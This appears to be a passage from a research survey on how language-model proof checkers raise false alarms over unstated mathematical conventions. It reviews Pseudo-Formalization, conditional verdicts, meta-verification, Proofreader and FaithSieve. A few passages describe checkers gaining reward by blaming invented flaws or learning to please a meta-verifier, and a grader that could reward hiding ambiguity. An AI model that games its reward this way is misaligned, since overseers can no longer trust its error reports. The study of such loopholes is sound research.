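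False alarms may damage trust more than misses do. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave an automated aid to people monitoring a simulated system. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their performance more than one prone to misses. It made them less willing to act on its warnings and less willing to assume all was well when it gave none.

The closest evidence for technical work comes from programs that search code for bugs. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) reports that users of one such program, Coverity, began to ignore it when more than about 30% of its warnings were false. Users who had lost trust also dismissed complicated real bugs as false alarms, which made the program look even less reliable. The paper is the developers' account of selling Coverity to customers rather than a controlled study.

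Frequent false alarms don't always make people disregard real ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings that aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false, but the study found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored real ones or responded to them late. Controllers could see the aircraft for themselves and often acted before the alert. An expert reading a proof in a familiar field can also check the work directly, unlike a supervisor who relies on the checker because the work is too hard for them to judge.

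False alarms caused by conventions may affect trust differently from random ones because they tend to repeat. A reader who has dismissed ten complaints about missing factors of 2π will probably dismiss the eleventh. That saves time if the author uses definitions consistently, but the eleventh complaint could be about a line where the author did switch definitions.

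## How can a checker state its assumptions before judging?

Before judging a step, a checker can write down the definitions and conditions the step relies on. If the text doesn't specify a convention, the checker can give a conditional verdict or ask the author. Researchers have tested writing down assumptions first on mathematical proofs. In the test with the most detailed expert labels, this caught more errors than ordinary checking at about the same precision. The whole procedure seems to be untested. Most of the figures below count errors and false alarms of every kind, not only those involving conventions. The closest measurement of conventions comes from a study of Lean translations, in which some of the missing information was an unstated convention.

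### Writing out the premises of each step

The most developed method comes from a team at Stanford. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, they rewrite a proof as a set of modules in ordinary language. Each module is a triple (P, c, π), where P is a list of premises, c is a conclusion and π is a proof of c from P. Two graphs connect the modules:

- The dependency graph records which modules use the conclusions of others. It can't contain a loop, since the argument would then be circular.
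- The inheritance graph records which modules take over the premises of another. After "in this section, let S be a vector space", every claim in the section can use S without defining it again. A module has at most one parent, so it can't inherit conflicting definitions from two places.

The equation from the 2π example could become this module:

- **Premises:** f has a finite squared norm, and F(ξ) = ∫ f(x) exp(−2πixξ) dx.
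- **Conclusion:** ∫ |f(x)|² dx = ∫ |F(ξ)|² dξ.
- **Proof:** This is a standard theorem.

The definition is now next to the equation that depends on it. A checker that recalls the theorem with a factor of 1/(2π) can tell that its version uses a different definition of the transform.

The full system works in five steps:

1. **Translation.** A language model rewrites the proof as modules. Its instructions say that each variable must have one clear meaning within a statement, and that the model must not repair or strengthen the argument.
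2. **Faithfulness repair.** A model compares the modules with the original and looks for dropped assumptions, added arguments and changes in notation. If it finds any, the translator tries again. On competition problems the translator gets three attempts, and the system then uses the last one even if it still has flaws.
3. **Module checks.** A separate model call judges each module. The model sees the premises, including inherited ones, and the statements of any earlier results that the module uses. It takes those results as correct, but must confirm that they define their terms in the same way as the module does. The Stanford team calls this step Block Verification.
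4. **Calibration.** Another model compares the reported errors with the original proof, dismisses those that the rewriting introduced, and applies whatever level of strictness the user has chosen.
5. **Repetition.** The system can repeat the process several times and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

In one case, the checker caught an error in a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. An early statement said that a set S can't contain both a number d and its opposite −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The checker could compare the two because the module for the lemma quoted the earlier statement in full. This was a reasoning error, but the same comparison should also expose a definition that changes between modules.

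Short modules also keep each check small. If no part of a module is longer than L characters and inheritance is at most D levels deep, the length of text needed for a single check is proportional to L(L + D + 1), however many modules the proof has. The team expects this to help because language models tend to perform worse as their input grows.

### What the tests found

The first test compared Pseudo-Formalization with an ordinary checker that read each solution in one call. Both used GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 machine-written solutions to competition problems with a label for every step. After eight runs, both had found around 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization had wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

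A checker can raise fewer false alarms on individual steps and still reject as many correct proofs, because one remaining false alarm is enough to reject a proof. When the researchers scored whole proofs instead of steps, their method caught more of the flawed ones, but its precision wasn't consistently better.

For the second test, the team built ArxivMathGradingBench from mathematics preprints whose authors had later corrected them. The team searched the revision notes for words such as "error" and "lemma", had a model discard notes about typos and formatting, and checked the rest by hand. The main text describes 100 preprints with 109 known errors, but an appendix gives the final number of preprints as 35. A checker reads the uncorrected version and lists where it sees errors. It gets credit for naming the right theorem or lemma even if its objection is wrong.

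Pseudo-Formalization found more of the known errors and made fewer unmatched reports, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs. An unmatched report isn't necessarily a false alarm, because a paper may contain errors that its authors never noticed or mentioned. The filter kept corrections of a "missing factor", so some of the known errors may involve conventions, but the benchmark doesn't label which ones.

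The third test, FirstProofGradingBench, has the best labels but the smallest sample. It contains 16 machine-written proofs of research problems, and expert referees found 24 errors in 13 of them. A checker must correctly identify both where each error is and why it is wrong. In a single run with GPT-5.5, Pseudo-Formalization had a recall of 0.66 at a precision of 0.77, while the ordinary checker had a recall of 0.54 at a precision of 0.76.

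The difference in recall is about three errors. A language model also decided which reports matched the errors the referees had identified. When the researchers reviewed eight of the matches credited to their method, they disagreed with two. The result is encouraging, but a few different judgments could change it noticeably.

The method is also expensive. At the prices the team used, one check of a Hard2Verify solution cost about 17 cents, compared with 2 cents for the ordinary checker. One check of a research paper cost about 97 cents, compared with about 9 cents.

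### Which parts of the method help?

The team repeated the Hard2Verify test with parts of the system removed:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No faithfulness check | Slightly worse than the full method, and about a quarter cheaper |
| One call judges all the modules together | Worse than the full method, but better than the ordinary checker |
| Calibration accepts every reported error | Worse than the ordinary checker |
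| No rewriting, one call per original step, with the whole solution visible | Fewer false alarms, but many more missed errors |
| No rewriting, one call per original step, with only that step and the problem visible | Much worse than all the others |

The improvement comes from modularity and explicit premises together, not just from splitting the work into small checks. Without the rewriting, the checker needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as the ordinary checker found in one. Rewriting helped even when a single call judged all the modules, and separate checks improved the results further. None of these runs removes only the definitions or changes only a convention, so they don't show how many convention mismatches the method prevents.

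The team also gave the module checker different instructions about conventions for different tests. On Hard2Verify, they told it to reject a proof that used a term in two senses and not to resolve ambiguities itself. On the expert-refereed proofs, it had to identify the object the author meant and ignore differences in naming. If one coherent reading made every use of a term correct, the checker had to adopt that reading.

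The second rule would have prevented the false alarm about the paper that used Z for a vector of probabilities. It would also pass the equation in the 2π example if the definition were missing, because the equation is true for ordinary frequency. But it would still pass the equation if the author meant angular frequency and forgot the factor of 2π. The ordinary checker in that test followed the same rule, so the comparison does not measure how well the rule works.

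Rewriting can't supply a definition that the author left out. The translator's instructions require precise definitions but forbid additions, so if F is undefined, the translator must leave the gap or guess. A checker can report the gap by giving a conditional verdict.

### A procedure for conditional verdicts

A checker could reach a conditional verdict in five steps:

1. List the symbols and terms that have more than one standard reading.
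2. Infer the author's choice from the definitions and from how the rest of the text uses the term.
3. Of the choices that remain open, keep only those that change the verdict on some step.
4. Judge the work under each remaining combination, holding the conventions fixed from beginning to end.
5. Report the result for each combination, or ask the author which one applies.

Suppose the checker receives only an excerpt of the proof in the 2π example. The excerpt states that f and its Fourier transform F have equal squared norms, but doesn't define F. Cook's eight definitions come from three binary choices: the sign of the exponent, whether the exponent contains 2π, and whether the integral is multiplied by 1/√(2π).

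The sign drops out at step 3. Reversing it replaces F(ξ) with F(−ξ), which reflects the graph of F without changing its squared norm. Four combinations remain:

| 2π in the exponent? | 1/√(2π) in front? | Squared norm of F | Equal norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Same as f | True |
| No | No | 2π times that of f | False |
| No | Yes | Same as f | True |
| Yes | Yes | 1/(2π) times that of f | False |

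The last combination is rare, so the checker could report: "This is correct if F uses ordinary frequency, or angular frequency with a factor of 1/√(2π) in front. If F uses angular frequency with no factor in front, the right side needs a factor of 1/(2π). How is F defined?"

Often the checker won't need to ask. If the definition is in the text, step 2 settles the convention. If the text only gives the transform of f′ as 2πiξF(ξ), Cook's method of working backwards from the formulas leaves one common definition and one rare one. The checker can then pass the equation and name the definition it assumed. But it shouldn't use the disputed equation as evidence for the convention, because an author who had forgotten a factor would then always appear to be using a definition that doesn't need one.

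Step 4 holds the conventions fixed so that the checker doesn't pass a proof that mixes them. For instance, the earlier proof about the squared norm of f′ fails in every branch, so the checker can reject it outright.

### Too many combinations

A set of k two-way choices has 2^k combinations, so three choices give eight and ten give 1,024. At the Stanford team's cost of 97 cents per research paper, checking a paper under all 1,024 combinations would cost nearly $1,000.

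The first three steps should eliminate most choices. Physicists, for instance, use different sign conventions for the metric, which measures distance in space and time. If the time term is negative, the squared momentum of a particle of mass m is −m² (in units where the speed of light is 1), and under the opposite convention it is +m². The textbook *Geometries of Quantum Field Theories* (2026) declares the first convention but adds that the choice should matter almost nowhere in the book. A checker could drop the convention for nearly every page but would have to keep it for an equation containing the squared momentum.

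The checker can also test choices separately when they affect unrelated steps. If ten two-way choices each affect a different step, and no later step combines them, the checker needs 20 short checks, two per step, instead of 1,024 readings of the whole paper. The dependency graph of a Pseudo-Formal proof would help because it shows which later modules rely on a given step.

A checker must test choices that affect the same step together. In the first row of the Fourier table, either removing the 2π from the exponent or adding the factor in front makes the equation false, but making both changes keeps it true. A checker that tried only one change at a time would miss the third row and wrongly conclude that the equation holds only for ordinary frequency.

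Whether a choice matters also depends on what the checker has to decide. Euclid proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. His definition of "isosceles" excludes equilateral triangles, while many modern writers include them. The theorem is true under either definition, so a checker verifying the proof can ignore the difference. The difference does matter when a checker compares the theorem with a Lean version that also includes equilateral triangles, because the two statements have the same scope only under the modern definition.

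### Do models notice a missing convention?

The procedure fails at step 1 if the checker doesn't notice that a term has two readings. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, tested this with informal statements and their Lean translations. Models had to match phrases with pieces of code and mark each match as faithful, unfaithful or undecidable from the available text. In 85 items, the researchers withheld definitions, notation or assumptions that the verdict depended on. Another 61 items had a definite answer even without that material.

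The table covers the same 85 items with and without the missing material.

| Model | Recognised as undecidable without it | Judged correctly with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.2% | 96.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.5% | 93.7% |
| GLM-5 | 14.5% | 65.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 8.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 91.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.6% | 82.4% |

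For the triangle theorem, one of the items, GPT-6 Astra gave the right verdict every time when the researchers stated either definition of "isosceles". When they stated neither, it called the Lean version faithful in all three attempts. It did better on an exercise about matrices whose Lean version assumed real entries. The informal text didn't specify the kind of entries, and Astra marked the item undecidable all three times.

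For each of the 85 items, Feng and colleagues also wrote a second context that reversed the correct verdict. For 52 of them, Astra judged both versions correctly in every attempt but never recognised that the verdict was open when given neither context. This suggests that a checker should work through a prepared list of the field's conventions instead of relying on the model to notice an ambiguity.

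These percentages cover ordinary definitions as well as conventions, since both were withheld. Under the strict scoring, a model that correctly marked one phrase undecidable still failed the item if it marked any other phrase unfaithful.

A model can also lack the knowledge to list the readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the readings that a question allows from those that a particular model knows and can answer. In its example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films, and a model that knows only one film would not detect the ambiguity. On a set of general questions, even the strongest model tested knew far fewer valid answers, on average, than the questions allowed.

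Tang and colleagues' method for probing a model's knowledge could also test a checker's list of conventions. The model proposes answers, writes a more specific question for each, and answers each question several times. A reading stays on the list only if the model reliably gives the same answer to its question. Tang and colleagues also treat two clarifications as equivalent if they lead to the same answer, much as the conditional verdict above groups the two definitions that make the norms equal. But this kind of test can't recover a convention that the model has never encountered.

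### When to ask the author

Even models that recognise an ambiguity rarely mention it unprompted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, but the models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time when told only to answer. Giving them relevant passages made them ask even less often.

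Asking every checker to look for ambiguity would create a different problem, because most of the models in that study also called many clear questions ambiguous. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone made models either ask about every query or ask vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They instead trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the query was ambiguous, and the other on how much more likely the right answer becomes, according to a second model, after the user replies.

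That second reward fits a checker's choice between giving a conditional verdict and asking a question. A checker would learn very little by asking "Please clarify your notation", but the answer to "Does your transform have 2π in the exponent?" would rule out half the rows of the Fourier table. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) similarly recommends asking only if the answer would change the decision, because every question takes up the user's time. All three studies concern general questions or dialogue, not checking technical work, and newer models may behave differently.

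A checker can't always ask which convention the work uses, because an old paper's author may be unavailable and a program that scores thousands of answers during training has nobody to consult. The checker can still report its verdict under each convention.

### Who should state the conventions?

The author is the best person to say which convention a text uses, and it usually takes one line. The physics paper *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) briefly lists the sign of its metric and its exact definitions of derivatives, torsion and curvature. A checker that starts with this list does not need to infer these conventions.

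People who write problem sets also have a responsibility to state their assumptions. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that some draft problems had unstated conventions or undefined notation, which the researchers fixed by rewording the problems. One problem now specifies how to normalise its oscillators and order its operators, details that can change the answer. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) describes a formula from the theory of superconductors that often carries a factor of 1/2 by convention. Unless prompted carefully, language models may include or omit the factor inconsistently, which changes every later calculation.

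A grader can also require whoever answers to state their conventions. *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade answers to 1,034 problems from university physics exams. If an answer differs from the reference only by a convention, such as Gaussian instead of SI units, the grader accepts it only if the response states that convention. This rule is easy to apply and rewards clear writing. However, the grader also rejects any response that "hedges between alternatives", which could include a correct conditional answer to an ambiguous problem. Training with such a grader could therefore reward a model for picking one reading without mentioning the other.

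Authors can't list every convention, because they have often stopped noticing the ones they leave out. When Sun's checker rejected the Lie group proof, it was better placed than the author to find the unstated condition, but the author was better placed to say whether the proof relied on it. It makes sense for authors to declare choices that vary within their field and for checkers to report any others they had to assume.

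Recent proposals for AI-assisted mathematics call for more disclosure, but not specifically for a statement of conventions. In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) argues that people who publish proofs by language models should explain them, release the prompts and software details, and provide a version that a proof assistant can check. He also cites the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which calls on authors to disclose their use of language models, look for earlier work, and provide formal versions where feasible. A faithful formal version would settle many questions about conventions, but writing one takes much more work than listing notation.

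Stating premises should take less work when a machine writes the proof. The Stanford team suggests training models to write in Pseudo-Formal style from the start, which they expect to be much easier than finding a correct proof. This training would also avoid the risk that a translator changes the argument.

Readers may ignore a long list of assumptions, especially if a checker reports every term that could conceivably have two meanings. None of these studies tests whether they do. For the expert-refereed proofs, the Stanford team told its checkers to examine every important definition but include only those that caused a problem in their error reports.

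A checker giving a conditional verdict can mention only the conventions that would change it. In the 2π example, it would mention the definition of the transform but not the sign of its exponent. The checker should still keep the full list of conventions, because one that makes no difference to a proof may matter to someone who reuses the result. For example, a reader who takes the formula for the transform of f′ from the same paper will need to know the sign.

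## How can a reported error be tested?

A second checker can review the report, a program can search for a counterexample, or a proof assistant can check the disputed step. Each of these tests can give a wrong result if it relies on a misreading of the author's symbols. Running the same checker many times removes random mistakes, but not a wrong convention that every run shares. The studies below measure errors and false alarms in general, but none counts convention mismatches separately.

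At present a person often has to do the testing. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, names convention mismatches and demands for unnecessary generality as typical false alarms. It treats every reported error as a lead for a person to sort, but doesn't measure how well the sorting works.

### Checking the checker

Rejecting a proof involves two claims, that the proof is wrong and that a particular flaw makes it wrong. Training often rewards a checker only for getting the first claim right. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). If experts gave a proof the score s and the model gave it s′, the model's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

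Suppose experts gave a proof 0 because its argument was circular. A checker that also gave it 0, but blamed an imaginary sign error, would receive the full reward. Meta-verification, a second check that asks whether the reported errors are real, removes this loophole in three steps:

1. Experts rate the checker's written analyses. An analysis gets 0 if none of the flaws it reports is real and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording or final score is inaccurate.
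2. A second model, the meta-verifier, learns to predict these ratings.
3. The checker trains again, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.

In the example, the reward for reporting the nonexistent sign error drops from 1 to 0. A checker that reported both the circular argument and the sign error would get 0.5.

This training raised the average rating of the checker's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the ratings, so part of the increase may only reflect the checker learning to produce analyses that the meta-verifier accepts. The ratings also don't measure missed errors, because the meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious ones.

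A meta-verifier can also confirm a false alarm about a convention. The scoring rules in this study deny full marks to any proof that cites a result without proving it. That may suit competition problems, but research papers routinely cite results without proving them. A meta-verifier that judged a research paper by these rules would probably uphold an objection to an ordinary citation. In Shao and colleagues' system, one model can also serve as both verifier and meta-verifier, so it may bring the same unstated assumptions to both roles.

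They then used meta-verification to label new training proofs. The system analyses each proof several times and keeps a reported flaw only if most of several meta-checks confirm it. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. They say the labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure. If the meta-checks shared a wrong convention, most of them would confirm the resulting false alarm, which would become a training label.

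Kong and colleagues use the word "meta-verifier" for a different tool, which compares a checker's reasons with an expert's notes on the same proof. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time, but it can test an alarm only if an expert has already reviewed the proof.

### A defender and an arbiter

Proofreader, an open-source tool from Vanderbilt University, uses several separate model calls to test each reported error. Ward, in *Proofreader*, describes it as a way for authors to check their own papers before submission. It runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works in four main steps:

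1. An auditor reads the paper and reports possible flaws in its proofs.
2. If the auditor has an idea for a counterexample, a separate agent receives that idea and the statement of the result. It writes and runs Python programs to find a concrete case.
3. A defender makes the strongest case for the paper. It sees the auditor's conclusion but not the detailed reasoning behind it.
4. An arbiter reads the audit, the counterexample report and the defence. It upholds the alarm, dismisses it or recommends that a person decide.

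Keeping the agents apart prevents the auditor's account from influencing the others, but it can leave them without definitions they need. The agent in step 2 receives only the result and the sketch of a counterexample. If the paper defined a symbol ten pages earlier, the agent may have to guess what it means. Ward doesn't report whether this causes false alarms.

Proofreader gives separate verdicts on whether the result is true and whether the proof is sound. This is useful for cases like the shortest-perimeter proof described earlier, where the theorem is true, so no counterexample exists and the author only needs to repair the argument. If Proofreader finds no counterexample within its search budget, it relabels the result "likely true" and re-examines the faulty step. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence, though, if the only counterexamples are rare or very large.

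Ward's case study concerns a 2020 paper by Sanjoy Baruah on scheduling jobs on computer processors. The paper expresses the problem as a list of constraints for a solver. A variable x₁₂ equals 1 if job 1 runs before job 2, and x₂₁ equals 1 if job 2 runs first. The published constraint was:

x₁₂ + x₂₁ ≤ 1

This stops both jobs from going first, but it allows both variables to be 0. Neither order then applies, so the constraints that add up the processing time have no effect. Proofreader found a counterexample with two jobs that each need three units of time on the same processor and must finish by time 5. One of them can't finish before time 6, yet the schedule satisfies the published constraints. Replacing ≤ with = fixes the problem.

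Omitting the condition that one job must come before the other is a real error, because a solver uses only the constraints it receives. A human reader might take the order for granted and see the missing condition as an unstated convention.

Baruah's public errata list now includes an error in this formulation. The entry describes a failure when jobs on the same processor start at the same time, and Ward argues that this is the same defect. The entry wasn't there when Proofreader first ran, but it points to a corrected version in a 2020 dissertation, so the model could have seen the correction in its training data.

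One confirmed error doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Ward ran early versions of the tool on many papers by established researchers, but doesn't publish the number of findings because people are still checking them. He says the most common false alarm was reporting an acceptable omission of well-known material as a gap. This resembles the "over-strict penalization" that Kong and colleagues found.

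To reduce these false alarms, the auditor must check whether a missing step appears in a companion report, follows from a standard result or makes no logical difference. Authors can add their field's standard results to the tool's list, which in effect records a convention about how much detail to include. Another agent compares theorems restated from earlier work with the originals to check for dropped conditions. If it also compared definitions, it might catch formulas copied from books with different Fourier conventions.

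### When a counterexample is a false alarm

Anyone can run a counterexample, which makes it strong evidence. But it tests the author's claim only if the program uses the author's definitions.

Suppose a statistics paper states that the sample variance is unbiased, which means its average over all possible samples equals the true variance. A checker tests this on a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, so the true variance is 1/4. Two tosses have four equally likely outcomes. For each one, the checker adds the squared distances from the sample's mean and divides by either n − 1 or n, where n = 2 is the number of tosses.

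| Sample | Dividing by n − 1 | Dividing by n |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Many textbooks divide by n − 1, but NumPy, a widely used Python library, divides by n by default. A script that uses NumPy's default gets 1/8 and reports that the theorem is false. Its arithmetic is correct and anyone who runs it will get the same answer, but the report is a false alarm if the paper divides by n − 1. If the paper divides by n, the error is real, and a script that divided by n − 1 would miss it.

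A reader therefore needs to know whether the input meets the author's conditions, as in the midpoint example, and whether the program calculates what the author defined. *ComBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems in combinatorics, includes a check of this kind. Its Python programs test whether a proposed object solves a problem, and a language model compares each program with the original problem and the written plan to see whether the program still tests the same claim. The same comparison could help with counterexamples, although the comparing model may use the same wrong convention as the model that wrote the program.

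### Dismissing an alarm by quotation

Some false alarms come from the checking process itself. For example, if Pseudo-Formalization drops a definition while rewriting a proof, its module checker may report that the author never gave one. A later model, the calibrator, has to filter out such alarms.

For the tests on expert-refereed proofs, the prompts in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* let the calibrator dismiss an alarm only if it can quote a passage from the original proof that supplies what was reported as missing or misstated. Disagreeing with the mathematical objection is not enough. If the calibrator can't find such a passage, it must accept the alarm as genuine.

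This rule protects against rewriting errors and stops the calibrator from using a plausible argument to excuse a real mistake. But the calibrator can't quote a convention that the proof leaves unstated. Under the quotation rule, it would have to let Sun's Lie group false alarm stand, because the proof never says that the group is linear. In the 2π example, the calibrator could quote the definition of the transform if the proof contained one, but not if the author had relied on the field's custom.

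This is an inference from the prompt, and the Stanford team doesn't report how often it happens. It should be less common because the module checker in the same test is instructed to adopt any coherent reading that makes every use of a term correct, so it should raise few alarms about conventions. But when it does raise one by mistake, the calibrator can't correct it.

The calibrators in the team's other tests had looser rules. On competition problems, the calibrator could decide whether a reported error was genuine, and its instructions allowed valid standard facts without a full explanation. The team didn't compare the strict and looser rules on the same proofs.

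Letting the calibrator give a conditional verdict could solve the problem. The calibrator would have to name the convention, quote a standard source that follows it and show that the disputed step is correct under that convention. The module checker in this test can already search the web for definitions, so the sources should be accessible.

### What eight votes can fix

A language model can give different verdicts on the same proof, so researchers often run a checker several times. Under a unanimity rule, a proof passes only if every run accepts it. This catches flaws that only some runs detect. If each of eight runs has an independent 40% chance of detecting a flaw, at least one will detect it 98% of the time, but a majority will do so only 17% of the time.

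Requiring every run to accept a proof also increases false alarms. If each run wrongly rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, and the runs' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of eight runs rejects it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The table compares this with runs that share a wrong convention and therefore all reject the same 5% of valid proofs.

| Rule for rejecting a proof | Valid proofs rejected, independent mistakes | Valid proofs rejected, shared convention |
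|---|---|---|
| A single run rejects it | 5% | 5% |
| At least five of eight runs reject it | 0.002% | 5% |
| Any of eight runs rejects it | 34% | 5% |

A majority vote across eight runs removes nearly all the false alarms that arise independently, but none that come from an assumption the runs share. If all eight assume angular frequency, they will all report the same missing factor of 2π.

Kong and colleagues' results suggest that checkers mostly repeat their mistakes from one run to the next. When they required all eight runs of their trained checker to accept a proof, acceptance of valid proofs fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%, while rejection of invalid ones rose from 77.0% to 85.0%. If the runs had been independent, all eight would have accepted about 19% of the valid proofs (0.814⁸).

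If the figures before and after the change come from the same runs, they also show how often the false alarms recurred across runs. The average run rejected 18.6% of the valid proofs, and 20.6% were rejected by at least one run. So when at least one run rejected a valid proof, about nine in ten runs did so on average. A majority vote could have lowered the false-alarm rate to about 17% at best. The runs may have shared a convention, a standard for detail or a mathematical mistake, but the figures don't show which.

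*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with many more votes. The small model Qwen3.5-9B judged 200 solutions to arithmetic, object-tracking and bracket-matching problems up to 241 times each. A single run correctly separated sound solutions from flawed ones 55.7% of the time. Taking the most common answer from all 241 runs lowered this to 53.0%. For 90 of the 200 solutions, the model gave the same answer every time.

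Giving the reviewers different roles didn't help much either. On 200 university-level proofs, a single call to GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict 87.0% of the time, compared with 86.5% for two critics and an adjudicator based on the same model. The critics and adjudicator resemble Proofreader's defender and arbiter, but they don't search for counterexamples, so the result doesn't show that Proofreader's version would fail.

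Repeated runs might be more useful if they deliberately assumed different conventions. For instance, half could assume ordinary frequency and half angular frequency. If only one half reports the error, the alarm depends on the convention. This approach seems to be untested.

### Evidence from Lean for a single step

Wang and colleagues had more success when they added evidence from Lean. Their system, FaithSieve, works in six steps:

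1. A model splits the proof into small steps and records what is known and what remains to be proved before and after each one.
2. It rates how suspicious each step looks, then selects the earliest suspicious step and up to six steps before it.
3. It writes out what each selected step must establish and translates this into Lean.
4. Another check scores how faithful the Lean statement is. If the score is too low, the statement goes back for revision.
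5. A model tries to prove the Lean statement, or its negation if the step looks wrong. If it fails within ten minutes, the result is "inconclusive".
6. A model combines the results and either accepts the proof or names the first wrong step.

(Simple sums go to a calculator instead of Lean.) The score in step 4 combines three ratings between 0 and 1:

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

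Because the ratings are multiplied, a statement with perfect premises but an entirely different conclusion scores 0.

In one example, a solution derives the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concludes that a = 4/3. Lean accepted a proof that a is not 4/3, which confirms the reported error. The paper's explanation gives the correct value as 4/5, which is also wrong. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. The Lean proof is still valid because it covers only the claim that a is not 4/3.

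The table compares FaithSieve with a single call to the same model, GPT-5.4.

| Test set | Valid proofs rejected, single call | Valid proofs rejected, FaithSieve | Invalid proofs accepted, single call | Invalid proofs accepted, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 33 of 153 (21.6%) | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 |
| University problems | 22 of 130 (16.9%) | 9 of 130 (6.9%) | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

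False alarms fell by more than half, with little change in misses. The method uses about 137 times as many tokens per problem as a single call. On the 200 short solutions, FaithSieve with Qwen3.5-9B reached 74.5% accuracy, while the 241 votes reached only 53.0% with about the same number of tokens.

The faithfulness check is the weak point. Two experts compared 135 Lean statements with the claims they were meant to express and found 20 unfaithful. The check had accepted 13 of them. Some added assumptions, while others were trivial or weaker than the original claim. The check is still useful, since loosening it lowered accuracy on the olympiad problems from 93.7% to 86.3%.

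Wang and colleagues warn that differences between Mathlib's definitions and ordinary conventions can make the result for a checkable claim inconclusive. FaithSieve doesn't treat an inconclusive result as proof of an error, so this is better than a false alarm. But if a translation with the wrong convention passes the faithfulness check, Lean may refute a claim that the author never made.

### An order of tests for one alarm

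Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for a single alarm. The evidence above suggests taking the tests in this order:

1. Restate the convention. Put the author's definition next to the disputed step. If the text doesn't give one, infer it from other formulas or list the standard possibilities.
2. Recheck the step. Give the step and its definitions to a fresh checker without the original objection, and use a proof assistant if the step is easy to translate.
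3. Seek a counterexample that meets the author's conditions and uses the author's definitions. If the search fails, the proof may still have a gap.
4. Ask the author, if the verdict still depends on an unstated choice.

Suppose a checker reports that the sample variance in the coin example is biased because its average is 1/8. If the paper defines the variance with n − 1, a recheck gives 1/4 and resolves the report at step 2. If the paper gives no definition and the rest of the text doesn't make it clear, the person handling the alarm can send the author both averages and ask, "Do you divide by n or n − 1?" Starting with the counterexample would be riskier, because a script using NumPy's default setting would produce 1/8 again and appear to confirm the false alarm.
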